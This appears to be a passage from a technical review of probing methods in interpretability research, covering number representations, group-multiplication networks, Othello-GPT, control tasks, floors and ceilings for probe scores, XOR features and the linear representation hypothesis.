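In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) later succeeded in recovering exact whole values from the vectors that language models assign to the tokens 0 to 999 before the first layer. For most of the models, their best probe was almost always right, even on numbers left out of its training data. As expected, it failed completely on random vectors and on shuffled data.

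The probe gives each of the thousand candidates a score and picks the highest. Kadlčík and colleagues calculate each candidate's weights from a set of sine and cosine waves with different periods, and the probe learns how to match these waves to the model's activations. Each score is still a weighted sum of the activations. An ordinary classifier would instead need separately trained weights for every candidate, so it could never recognise a number it had not seen in training.

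The label "375" worked once the probe could express its answer through many waves instead of one circle, so the label had not caused the earlier probe's failure. A wave with period 10 distinguishes 375 from 376 but not from 385. One with period 100 distinguishes it from 385 but not from 475, and one with period 1,000 distinguishes it from the remaining numbers below 1,000. Together the waves give the remainders 5, 75 and 375. The digits can be calculated from these remainders and vice versa, so the two descriptions contain the same information, and a successful probe for one doesn't rule out the other.

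Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the result to later layers and to ordinary sentences about topics like medicine and cooking. Their wave-based probes were more than 90 percent accurate in most of the layers and models they tested. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on artificial sums, but probes trained on artificial sums did much worse on ordinary sentences. The paper describes Levy and Geva's digits as one aspect of the representation.

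### Two descriptions of group multiplication

In the next case, two teams examined the weights of the same kind of network and described them using different variables.

The networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. A small example is the set of six moves that fit an equilateral triangle back into its own outline: leaving it alone, turning it by 120 or 240 degrees, and flipping it about one of three axes. Suppose the three places for its corners are A, B and C. If someone turns the triangle so that A goes to B, B to C and C to A, and then flips it to swap A and B, the corner that started at A ends at A, the one from B ends at C, and the one from C ends at B. The combined move is therefore the flip that swaps B and C. A network for this group would receive the two moves as input and have to pick the combined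 move from the six.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks through representation theory. A representation in this sense assigns a matrix ρ(x) to every operation x, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two operations. For the triangle, these can be the 2×2 matrices that turn or flip the plane. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then scores each possible answer z by multiplying the result by ρ(z⁻¹), which undoes z, and adding up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is 2 if the combined moves leave the triangle where it started, −1 if they turn it, and 0 if they flip it. In the example, the flip that swaps B and C scores 2, the other two flips score −1, and the three moves that aren't flips score 0.

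Chughtai and colleagues' main network combined rearrangements of five objects, which form a group called S₅ with 120 elements. Two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the parts of the network that were essential according to their account. Removing the rest did no harm and often improved performance.

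*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, describes the same kind of network using cosets instead of matrix multiplication. In the triangle example, cosets are sets such as "all moves that send A to B". As Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) summarise the argument in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, each neuron adds a number that depends on the first input to one that depends on the second. Each number is roughly the same for all members of a coset, and the two cancel when the combined operation belongs to a particular set. If they don't cancel, the neuron can raise the scores of the answers outside that set, so the network finds the answer by ruling out others.

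Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete. The representation account did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices. The coset account did not specify which numbers the neurons use, and many choices that cancel in the right cases would still give bad predictions. Their own explanation starts from a set of points that the matrices only rearrange, which for the triangle are its three corners.

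Give A, B and C the heights 1, 2 and 3, measured along some line through the triangle's plane. The network has one neuron for each pair of a start and a target. The neuron finds the place that the second move sends to the target, and subtracts from its height the height of the place where the first move sends the start. The result then passes through ReLU, so it is never negative. If the combined move takes the start to the target, the two places are the same and the neuron's output is zero. In the example, the nine neurons give these outputs:

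| Start | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each active neuron lowers the scores of the answers that take its start to its target and raises the scores of all others. Here the active neurons lower the scores of answers that take A to C, C to A or C to C. Each of the five wrong answers does at least one of these, and the right answer does none. If an active neuron subtracts its full output from the scores it lowers and adds half its output to the others, the right answer scores 2, and the wrong ones score 0.5 or −1.

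Both earlier descriptions apply to this calculation. The heights come from a triangle that the matrices turn and flip, as in the representation account. Each neuron's input from a move depends only on where that move sends one corner, or which corner it sends to one place, as in the coset account. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties has the form their explanation requires. They also explain an earlier finding, that networks learn one of two same-sized representations of S₅ much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set has 5 points for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so a complete calculation takes 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

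Interventions had not settled the dispute. Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by altering their networks in several ways, and the results did not contradict it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and they got similar results.

Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter test. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should help to prove that the network is accurate without checking every input. For S₅ there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 inputs, and checking them all showed that the 100 networks were 100 percent accurate on average. They wrote programs that use an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Using the coset account, the guaranteed minimum was 0 percent for every network. Using their own account, it was 50.4 percent on average, and the calculation took about a third of the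 time of the full check. That minimum was close to 100 percent for roughly half of the networks and 0 percent for the rest.

For about half of the networks, the combined explanation supports a proof of near-perfect accuracy. Many of the others clearly don't fit it, for instance because they lack some of the required neurons. Wu and colleagues caution that a proof that guarantees only 0 percent accuracy is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices that may have been too pessimistic. The coset account's observations about individual neurons held in all of their networks.

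### Cases in which relabelling did not help

OLMo 2 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, is a clear exception to the wave-based description of numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues found that its number tokens show little of the wave pattern, and neither their probe nor the older ones recovered the numbers well. Yet the model gets only 0.05 percent of simple additions and 0.37 percent of simple subtractions wrong, so it must have some usable record of which number is which. If the researchers had studied only this model, they might have concluded that language models store numbers imprecisely.

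Descriptions that researchers did not choose by hand can also fail. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* tried sparse autoencoders on its chess network. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, in this case 12,288 directions, so it could in principle find the right variables without anyone having to guess them. Edits based on these directions left the share of probability on legal moves at about 41 percent, almost the same as with no edit. The study suggests that the autoencoder had split the activations into parts that were useful for reconstructing them but did not match pieces, colours and squares.

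A label can also become decodable without much practical benefit. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) examined a small Llama model trained on addition. Linear probes could read the last digit of both numbers being added, but hardly ever the last digit of their sum. That digit depends on the other two much as the hallway lamp depends on its switches, and in base 2 the relation is exactly XOR. Extra training on numerical tasks made the sum's last digit easy to decode, but the model still failed at adding longer numbers.

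Published cases probably make relabelling look more successful than it is. A researcher who tries five labellings without success may have nothing to publish, while raising a probe's score from 75 to 99 percent by changing the labels is an interesting result. Researchers also have little reason to try other labels when the first ones work. For example, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, found that linear probes on a Llama model could identify relations such as "above" and "to the left of" almost perfectly, as well as non-linear probes could. There was therefore no failure for other spatial labels to fix, and the paper provides no comparison between labellings. Levy and Geva's list of 15 bases is unusual because it includes the labellings that failed as well as the one that worked. Without more such lists, researchers cannot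 tell how often probes fail because of the wrong labels.

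## What a probe's success or failure shows

A probe's score shows how well a particular type of probe, trained on particular inputs and labels, can decode a property from a particular layer. Changing any one of these can change the result, as changing the labels did for Othello-GPT. Researchers usually go further and conclude that the network represents the property if the score is high and doesn't if it is low.

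### Why information alone proves little

Othello-GPT computes its activations from the list of moves and nothing else. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, computing on data cannot increase what the data reveals about anything else. If I is the list of moves, T is the board and Φ(I) is the activations, then

information(T; Φ(I)) ≤ information(T; I)

where "information" is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The moves already determine the board completely, so the activations can't hold more about it than the raw input does. They could easily hold as much. Even an untrained network has all the information about the board if its random weights happen to keep different games distinguishable.

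In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from an encoding that keeps all the information in the input. The probe would then itself be working out the board position from the moves, and its success would show only that the network had kept the moves.

Hewitt and Liang's remedy was to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A two-layer probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The difference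 between a probe's two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the two-layer one. The two-layer probe's success is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, although its accuracy on the real tags is slightly higher.

Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). The probes may have scored higher on the first layer only because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

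One weakness of this method is that a random tag depends only on the word, so activations that record the word also contain everything needed to look up the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a new type of probe that scored 74.5 percent on random tags, making it the least selective of those compared by this measure, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks work best when they target a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the step. The control probes were therefore trained on real labels shuffled among activations from the same step. All 50 real probes beat their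 controls, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information instead. Their example is an encrypted message, which in the classical sense contains everything the plain text does, though it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. So they first fix a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f assigns a probability to every possible value of the property Y, given the data X. Its loss is the average of −log of the probability it gave to the true value. If H(Y|X) is the lowest loss that any predictor in V can reach with the data, and H(Y) the lowest without it, then the usable information is

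I_V(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

In the hallway lamp example, the lamp is lit in half of the cases, so without data the best prediction is even odds, with a loss of 1 bit. A linear probe that receives the two switch positions can do no better, so the usable information is zero. A two-layer probe can reduce the loss to zero, so for that class of probe the same switch positions contain 1 bit of usable information.

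Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because computation adds no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use. Probes that improve from layer to layer measure this gain.

The definition of usable information makes the choice of probe explicit, but it assumes the property Y has already been chosen. For linear probes, Othello-GPT's activations hold a lot of usable information about "mine" and "theirs" and very little about "black" and "white". Both results are correct, but they don't show which property a researcher should have probed for.

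### Floors and ceilings

A score also needs a scale. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg proposes two reference points. The floor is the best score reachable from a declared set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input permits. For a numerical property T, with O as the simple inputs, the floor is

floor = 1 − (average variance of T once O is known) / (total variance of T)

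and the ceiling has the same form with the full input in place of O. This quantity, R², is the share of the variation in T that the best prediction accounts for. For properties with a few possible values, such as the contents of a square, Garg uses accuracy. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

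In Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg trained predictors on three summaries of the moves, none of which requires computing captures. The first contains only the move number and the location of the square. The second adds whether anyone played there in the last four moves and, if so, who, along with the square's distance from the latest move. The third adds who placed the disc on the square and how long ago, so it describes the board as it would look if nobody ever flipped a disc.

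| Summary of the moves | Floor, black/white | Headroom recovered by linear probe | Floor, mine/theirs | Headroom recovered by linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and location | 0.62 | 33% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Plus who placed each disc | 0.80 | −30% | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear black/white probe scored 0.74, so against the third floor

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.06 / 0.20 = −0.30

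With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, the linear probe scored 0.986, which is 92 percent of the way from the floor to a perfect score (93 percent if the floor is rounded to 0.81). The third summary leaves out only the captures, so the probe recovers that share of what one can learn by computing them. Garg also gave a linear probe the third summary and the activations together. Adding the activations lowered its accuracy by 0.001 with black/white labels and raised it by 0.18 with mine/theirs labels.

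A negative U doesn't show that the activations lack information about colour. They encode ownership, which determines colour when combined with whose turn it is. Garg's non-linear probe found some of this information, scoring 0.89 and recovering 45 percent of the headroom, but it was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' two-layer probes, trained on far more data, were 98.3 percent accurate, which would be over 90 percent of the headroom. So U depends on both the network and how well the researcher trained the probe.

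### What floors do to other published results

Garg applied the same method to three well-known claims about language models. The first, by Gurnee and Tegmark, is that Llama-2 represents where places are and when people lived or when works appeared. Here the floor is a prediction from only the runs of two to four letters in each name. The ceiling is unknown, so Garg set it to 1, which can only make U smaller. The table gives the R² scores for the largest model.

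| Property | Floor from spelling | Probe | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location, US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Location, New York City places | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Date, historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Date, entertainment | 0.16 | 0.89 | 86% |
| Date, news headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% |

The spelling of a place's name predicts its location surprisingly well, but the worldwide result holds up despite this. The New York result does not, because names there often contain a borough or a street number. A smaller Llama-2 model scored 0.22 on New York, below the score from spelling alone.

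Marks and Tegmark's claim that models represent the truth of statements along a direction holds up in the most important test, where a probe is trained on one kind of statement and tested on another. For statements that one number is larger than another, wording alone predicts truth with 99 percent accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on those statements shows little about whether the model represents truth. But when Garg trained the wording predictor on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish-English translations, it scored 49 percent, no better than guessing, while the published probes scored 97 percent.

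The last claim, by Chen and colleagues, is that Llama-2-Chat represents its user's age, gender, education and income. Their best probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate, and a simple word-counting classifier scored 92 to 98 percent. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself had written the conversations by playing users with given attributes. The wording reveals those attributes by design, so we can't tell from this data whether Llama-2-Chat represents them.

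The ceiling matters when the data changes. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. On data with much more random error in each study, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The score fell because the new data contained less information about total precision. The share of headroom recovered rose slightly, from (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 78 percent to (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 82 percent.

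Probes can also have similar scores but recover different shares of the headroom, or the reverse. For scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, a probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, with floors of 0.60 and 0.13, but it recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57 and 52 percent. Across four datasets the share ranged from 28 to 57 percent. Garg's other two cases were less sensitive to the choice of floor. Probes recovered 69 and 82 percent of the headroom for two orbital energies in a model fine-tuned on molecules, and 72 and 53 percent for two components of the force on a monkey's arm in recordings from its brain.

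The floor depends on which simple inputs the researcher chooses, and a richer set would raise it. In Othello, a rule of thumb that guesses captures without working them out would give a higher floor than any in the table. Garg therefore recommends choosing the inputs before looking at the probe's scores, and reporting several floors if no single choice is obvious.

### Random networks can pass too

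A floor measures how much a probe can predict from simple inputs. Random networks raise a different problem, because even a linear probe on a wide one can compute a complicated function of the input. Each number in the activation is a random weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a nonlinear function such as ReLU. With enough of these numbers, the probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the input by learning how to weight them, much as many short straight pieces can approximate a curve.

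Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested this in a simulation. They passed two hidden numbers through a fixed scrambling function and then through a network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, linear probes could recover both numbers almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. The first, reverse predictivity, linearly predicts the activations from the properties and measures how much of the variation in the activations this explains. In a simulated network 1,024 units wide, the result was about 0.2 without training, 0.78 with ordinary training, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. Linear probes had scored perfectly in all three cases. The second test, spectral concentration, checks whether the properties account for the directions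 along which the activations vary most. The third checks whether a probe trained under one set of conditions works under another.

These tests were applied to DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, using drawings of people and animals in two visual styles. Linear probes recovered the figures' positions with an R² of 0.88. An untrained copy scored 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe, so much of the apparent advantage of training depended on the probe's settings. Reverse predictivity separated the two networks more clearly, with 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained one. The trained network needed 17 leading directions to account for 90 percent of the variation linked to position, while untrained copies needed 55 to 59. When the probe was trained on one style and tested on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for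 the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

Reverse predictivity is harder to interpret than these figures suggest. In larger versions of DINOv3, the probes did better (0.914 against 0.855) but reverse predictivity was lower (0.169 against 0.257). On two standard sets of test images, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one on probing but lower on reverse predictivity. A network that serves many purposes encodes much more than the properties on a researcher's list, so a low value may mean only that the list is short. Kutluozen and colleagues accept this and treat their tests as ways to rule out one strict kind of linear representation.

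They leave Othello for future work. The worry is smaller for Othello because Li and colleagues' probes for black and white, even those with two layers, did badly on an untrained copy of the network. Random features of that width evidently don't compute which discs have been captured.

### Language models and unwanted XORs

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks set out to refute a suggestion by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah had suggested that a model which represents two facts along directions will often represent their XOR (whether exactly one of them is true) along a third. Marks took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with negated ones, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Computing whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears has no obvious use for a language model,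 yet linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B recovered this XOR almost perfectly, and Marks concluded that Shah had been right.

Marks then shuffled the model's weights and repeated the test. The probes could still detect each word but did no better than 75 percent on the XOR, which is the score for answering "yes" whenever at least one of the words appears. The original result therefore seems to depend on something the model learned rather than on random features.

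In the replies, one commenter suggested interference. If a model consistently computes the first fact slightly differently when the second is true, a probe can detect the difference. Another commenter found that random networks did make XORs readable when the input contained many copies of each fact. Shah thought that some XORs are useful to the model and others are by-products, and that XORs of three or more facts should be rarer.

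The finding may not generalize. One researcher ran the same test on a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes were over 90 percent accurate on each fact but only 75 percent accurate on the XOR, a result the researcher called preliminary. Others reported that in Pythia-70m, a very small language model, the XOR score exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer at one point in training.

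*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how an XOR can become readable as a by-product. Newgas trained a small network to report, for every pair of inputs, whether both were on. Each neuron ended up with one of two weights for each input, a small positive one or a larger negative one. Any pair of inputs therefore divides the neurons into four groups. The table shows each group's approximate outputs, ignoring the other inputs.

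| Inputs | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither on | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| second on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| first on | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two middle groups and subtracting the last one twice gives 0, 0.15, 0.15 and 0. This matches the XOR of the inputs, although the network was not trained to compute it. Reading the XOR takes larger weights than reading one of the inputs, so a penalty on large weights will tend to make a probe favour simpler facts, such as the individual inputs.

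Networks don't always represent the XOR of two facts along its own direction. In Othello-GPT, a piece's colour is the XOR of ownership and turn, or its opposite, and linear probes can hardly tell the colours apart. But when a model represents two facts and their XOR along separate directions, a linear probe will succeed with any of the three labels, so its success can't show which of them the model relies on.

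A probe can also fail on new data even when the model represents the fact it was trained to detect. Suppose a model represents fact a, fact b and their product ab (which encodes their XOR) along three directions, with values of +1 and −1, and a researcher trains a probe for a on data in which b is always −1. In this data ab always equals −a, so both directions predict a equally well and the probe computes a − ab. On new data with b = +1, ab equals a, so the two terms cancel and the probe's output no longer depends on a. The problem is smaller if the product has a weaker signal. For example, if the values along its direction are half as large, the probe gives it half the weight, and the output on the new data is a − 0.25a = 0.75a. The sign is still right, but noise can flip it more easily. Marks found signs that XORs do have a weaker signal in LLaMA-2-13B, which would help to explain why probes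 often work on new data.

### Testing whether a probe carries over

Neuroscientists had already developed a test for this situation, which Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call cross-condition generalisation performance in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. It measures how well a probe works on conditions left out of its training, whereas an ordinary held-out test uses new examples of the same conditions. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of training a decoder to distinguish circles from triangles using only red shapes, then testing it on blue ones.

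The result depends on how the activity for the four kinds of shape is arranged. If the four points lie at random positions in a space with enough dimensions, a linear decoder can separate them by shape, by colour, or by the XOR of the two, but on average none of these decoders carries over better than chance. If the points form a square, shape and colour both carry over, and the XOR isn't linearly decodable. Bending the square by moving its corners out of the plane makes all three labels decodable, while shape and colour still carry over. A carry-over test can therefore distinguish a bent square from a random arrangement, which an ordinary test can't do.

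Bernardi and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys that responded to four pictures under two sets of rules, which switched without warning. That made eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. They tested all 35 divisions, including the three they had designed into the task (rule set, reward and correct action). In the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex, linear decoders for several variables also worked on conditions they had not been trained on, even though a linear decoder could read many of the other divisions too.

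Nanda's first experiment on Othello-GPT in effect tested whether a probe trained on black's turns would carry over to white's. The probe worked fairly well on white's turns only when its answers were swapped, which suggests that "mine" describes what the direction tracks better than "black" does.

A score well below chance is also informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder trained to tell from neural activity whether a person's own position in a hunting game was on the left or right of the screen. It scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey the person was chasing and 0.32 on that of the other prey. Both scores were far from those obtained with shuffled labels, and the paper interprets the lower one as a sign that the other prey's position is encoded along the same axis in the opposite direction.

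Probes of language models vary a good deal in how well they work on data unlike their training data. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect one kind of grammatical error often worked on others, though probes tested on the kind they were trained on were 7 to 14 percent more accurate on average, depending on where in the sentence they read the activations. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that rated the proficiency of language learners scored 0.587 on familiar collections of essays and 0.379 on new ones. Their lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper suggests that they may have learned which topics and languages went with high ratings.

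A probe can also work under new conditions only because they share a wording cue with the old ones. Garg's comparison for the truth probes checks for this by testing the wording predictor on the same new statements. The comparison can also reveal cues that reverse. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the wording predictor scored 0 percent, and the published probes scored 7 or 55 percent, depending on the model.

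### What a failure leaves open

A probe may fail because the labels are poorly chosen or because the researcher read the wrong layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a probe for the direction of cause and effect, trained on one set of questions and tested on another. Up to layer 16 it did little better than chance on the second set, but at layer 24 it was 84 to 91 percent accurate. The place within a layer can matter too. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), reading from a particular component 60 percent of the way through a language model worked better than reading the final residual stream, the usual choice.

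A probe can fail because of its data. There may be too little data, as with Garg's non-linear probes. The data may mix conditions in which the same direction has opposite meanings, as with black's and white's turns. Or the inputs may not contain enough information about the property for any network to do well.

A probe's success also depends on its type. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that activations can contain a lot of information about a property in a form so non-linear that a simple predictor can use little of it. Kutluozen and colleagues add that a linear probe can fail even when a network stores every feature along a direction, if the network has more features than dimensions and the directions therefore overlap.

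To show credibly that a network does not represent a property, a researcher would have to address each of these explanations. The ceiling should be well above the floor, so that there is something to find. The same procedure should succeed on another property of similar difficulty that the network is known to represent, which shows that the data and training were adequate. Both linear and non-linear probes should fail at every layer. The researcher should also have tried the plausible relabellings, especially those that combine the property with whatever changes from one input to the next, such as whose turn it is.

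Even then, the network's behaviour can show that it represents a property the probe failed to find. Every probe for numbers failed on OLMo 2 32B, but the model answers nearly all simple sums correctly, so it must represent the numbers in some form. A probe's failure is the most convincing evidence that a property is absent when the network also fails at tasks that require that property. Otherwise, the failure shows only that this type of probe could not recover the property from these activations with these labels.

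### The cost of trying many labels

Trying more labels makes a failure more convincing and a success less so. Suppose a network holds none of K properties, and the probe for each has a probability α of passing the test by luck. If these events are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − α)^K

Eight conditions can be divided into equal halves in 35 ways. If a network represents none of these divisions and a probe for each is tested independently at the usual 5 percent significance level, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is 83 percent. The number of divisions grows quickly with the number of conditions, reaching 6,435 for sixteen.

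If a researcher uses a held-out test to choose among labels, the best score can still be due to luck. On 100 held-out examples with two equally common answers, a worthless probe scores 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 35 such probes would typically score about 60 percent. With 10,000 independent examples, the best would score about 51 percent. Luck is therefore a serious concern for small datasets and modest improvements, but it can't explain the rise from 75 to 99.6 percent in Othello, which Nanda and colleagues measured on 1,000 games, or why base 10 worked so much better than nearly all of Levy and Geva's other bases.

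Small datasets can also mislead by pushing a probe's accuracy below chance. Some of Marks's probes scored well below 50 percent. Marks had split a few thousand statements into a training set and a test set. If statements about India happened to be true more often than average in the training set, they had to be true less often in the test set, so a probe that learned this pattern would do worse than chance. Marks then repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs as a check.

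The simplest safeguard is to search on one set of data and score the best candidate once on another. Garg divided the Othello games into three parts, trained the probes on the first, used the second to choose the layer and type of probe for each square, and scored the result once on the third. Splitting by game matters because positions from the same game resemble each other. A researcher who cannot spare the data can divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of labellings, which gives about 0.14 percent for 35 labellings. Another option is to shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search many times, and compare the best real score with the best scores from the shuffled searches. All of these corrections require counting every labelling tried, including those that failed.

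None of them prevents a label from winning the search because it is easy to predict. In Othello, "empty" against "occupied" would beat almost any other labelling, on any amount of new data. But Garg's third summary of the moves already includes whether anyone has played on a square, so the floor for this label is 1 and a probe cannot score above it. A search that ranks labels by raw accuracy will favour such labels, so it should compare each label's score with that label's own floor.

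## The linear representation hypothesis and how it can be tested

Nanda presented the Othello result as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they reviewed assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a method such as linear probing. Researchers also mean different things by the term, so a finding that refutes one version of the hypothesis may not refute another.

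### Strong, weak and causal versions

The usual wording of the linear representation hypothesis comes from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues: neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. This wording doesn't specify whether the hypothesis applies to every feature. In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are.

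A single feature that a network uses but doesn't store along a direction would refute the strong version, but no single feature could refute the weak one. If any property of the input counts as a feature, the weak version is true of every network, trained or not. For example, the first of the 512 numbers in an Othello-GPT activation depends only on the moves, so it is a property of the input, and a probe with a weight of 1 on that number and 0 on the rest reads it perfectly. The weak version can therefore be false only if "feature" means something narrower, such as a property that people already have a name for.

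Park, Choe and Veitch proposed three more precise versions of the hypothesis in 2024, for concepts that distinguish pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". In the table, h(word) is the activation for a word, and v is a single vector that should work for every pair.

| Version | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | The differences within all pairs lie along one line | h(queen) − h(king) ≈ v |
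| Measurement | A linear probe can read the concept | h(word)·v is higher for female words |
| Intervention | Adding a vector changes the concept | h(king) + αv ≈ h(queen) |

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the intervention version in terms of output, so that adding a multiple of v must make the concept more probable in the model's prediction. According to Lee and colleagues, the edit should also not change any concept that can vary independently of the first, as a word's language can vary independently of its gender.

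Part of this is true by construction at the last layer. A language model gives each possible next token y a probability proportional to e raised to the power h·u_y, where h is the final activation and u_y is a fixed vector for that token. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king)

A language model's preference for one token over another, such as "queen" over "king", is always a weighted sum of the entries in its final activation, even in a randomly initialized model. The empirical claim is that the vector of weights for "queen" over "king" points in nearly the same direction as those for other pairs, such as "actress" over "actor". In LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues found this pattern for gender, English and French translations, and countries and their capitals, among others, but not for parts and wholes.

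They also showed that the three versions coincide at the last layer with a suitable measure of angles and lengths, and reported that unrelated concepts are then at right angles. Later work weakened the second finding, because even random vectors are nearly at right angles in thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues add that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas experiments on sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness found the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. They list the mismatch as an open problem.

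### A claim about one feature at a time

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that applies to one case at a time. The researcher first names a model M, a location l in it, a feature f and a distribution D of inputs, then chooses a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The model linearly represents f if some matrix W and constant b exist such that

average over D of error(W·h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation at l for input x. This part is about the formation of a representation. A separate condition covers its use: given a linear representation, a specified edit to the activation must change the output as a real change in the feature would.

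Whether the claim holds for Othello-GPT depends on the choice of f. Let M be Li and colleagues' network, l the layer where the probe for ownership (mine or theirs) did best, and D all the turns of random games outside the training data. The error is the share of squares that the probe mislabels, and ε is 5 percent. If f is ownership, the error is 0.4 percent, so the network linearly represents f. If f is colour, the trained probes mislabelled at least 25 percent of squares at every layer, so the claim appears to fail.

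However, the definition requires only that suitable W and b exist, and training may not find the ones with the fewest errors. If the activations hold ownership and turn along separate directions, some linear probe labels three out of four discs correctly, while standard training produces a probe that performs close to guessing. Because 53 percent of squares are empty, the best probe would get only about 12 percent of all squares wrong. Colour would still fail at a tolerance of 5 percent but could pass at 15 percent despite the trained probe's score, so a researcher who chose ε after seeing the results could get either answer.

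Ownership also meets the condition for use, since edits along its direction made the network predict the moves that were legal on the edited board. The condition doesn't apply to colour, because it presupposes a linear representation. Yet Li and colleagues changed the network's predictions by editing colour through a two-layer probe, so a feature can fail this definition and still have a predictable effect on the output.

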